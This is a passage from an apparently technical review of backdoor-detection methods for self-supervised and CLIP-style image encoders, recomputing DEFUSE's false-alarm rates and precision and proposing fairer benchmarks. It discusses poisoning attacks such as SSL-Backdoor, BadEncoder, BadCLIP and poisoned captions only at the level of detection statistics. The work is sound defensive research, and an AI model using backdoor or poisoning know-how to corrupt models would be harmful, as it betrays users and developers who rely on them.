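### The same calculation for images

Let *R* be a detector's recall, *F* the share of clean images it flags and π the share of images that carry a trigger. Its precision is

$$P = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

Against SSL-Backdoor, DEFUSE had a recall of 85.2% and a precision of 81.0%. On an even split (π = 0.5), the formula gives *F* = 0.852 × 0.19/0.81 = 0.20, so DEFUSE flagged about 20% of the clean images.

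Suppose only 1% of 10,000 images carry the trigger. DEFUSE would catch 85 of the 100 triggered images and flag about 1,980 of the 9,900 clean ones. Its precision would be 85/2,065, or about 4%.

Chen and colleagues' own test with 1% poison gives a similar result. DEFUSE caught 43.8% of SSL-Backdoor's poisoned images. If it removed the full 10% it was allowed, about 4.4% of the removed images were poisoned. The agreement is partly luck, because this test filtered training images rather than images in use.

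The 10% limit may also explain much of the fall in recall from 85.2% to 43.8%. A detector that flags 20% of clean images must use a stricter threshold to stay within the limit, so it misses more poison. The same calculation gives false alarm rates of about 17% for BadEncoder and 19% for BadCLIP, and DEFUSE's recall fell for both, to 39.4% and 73.4%. For poisoned captions, the false alarm rate was about 8%, within the limit, and recall hardly changed (98.0% and 92.6%).

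### What a fair comparison would fix

Every defence should be tested on the same attacked encoders, with the attack's success rate reported for each. The DEFUSE comparison does this in its main test, but its test with 1% poison is harder to interpret. In that test, SSL-Backdoor succeeded 51.2% of the time without a defence and 70.9% after DBCL had filtered the data. Filtering shouldn't strengthen a backdoor. The undefended figure matches the one in the main test, where poison made up about 0.5% of the data, so the undefended encoder may have been trained on less poison than the filtered one. If both had the same amount, results must vary so much between training runs that each test needs several repeats.

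Comparisons should also distinguish between defences that check encoders, those that check training images and those that check images in use. The older filter Beatrix, for example, caught at most 2.8% of poisoned training images in Pan and colleagues' tests when the trigger was a patch. In *The Platonic Defense*, Chen and colleagues tested it on images submitted to a finished encoder, and its AUROC averaged 0.97 over seven attacks, slightly above the 0.94 of their own method. Other conditions also differed, but a poisoned training image usually shows the target class, so its embedding looks less out of place than that of a triggered image in use.

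Comparisons should state which outside resources each defence uses and, where possible, make them equal. DEFUSE used two large pretrained models and roughly 900,000 clean ImageNet images, while DBCL needs only the suspect encoder and data. An operator who has the extra resources may be right to use them, but the difference in scores then reflects the resources as well as the method.

Thresholds should be set using only clean images. A test could set every detector to flag 1% of clean images and then report its recall. Neither rate depends on the share of test images that carry a trigger, so readers could calculate the precision for whatever share they expect. Anyone who reruns an older defence should first reproduce its original result, because a low score could otherwise come from a faulty rerun, a missing step or an unsuitable image size.

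### Independent benchmarks

Neither of the 2026 comparisons is independent. DEFUSE and *The Platonic Defense* each present a new method, and Tuo Chen is the first author of both. DEFUSE cites no neutral benchmark of encoder defences from 2025 or 2026, though this is only weak evidence that none exists.

Dai and colleagues provided a more neutral test of attacks when they retested them in 2026, as part of a study of whether poisoning could watermark datasets. They found that the attacks were sensitive to experimental set-up. Detection rates probably are too, because a change that weakens an attack can also weaken the signs that a detector looks for.
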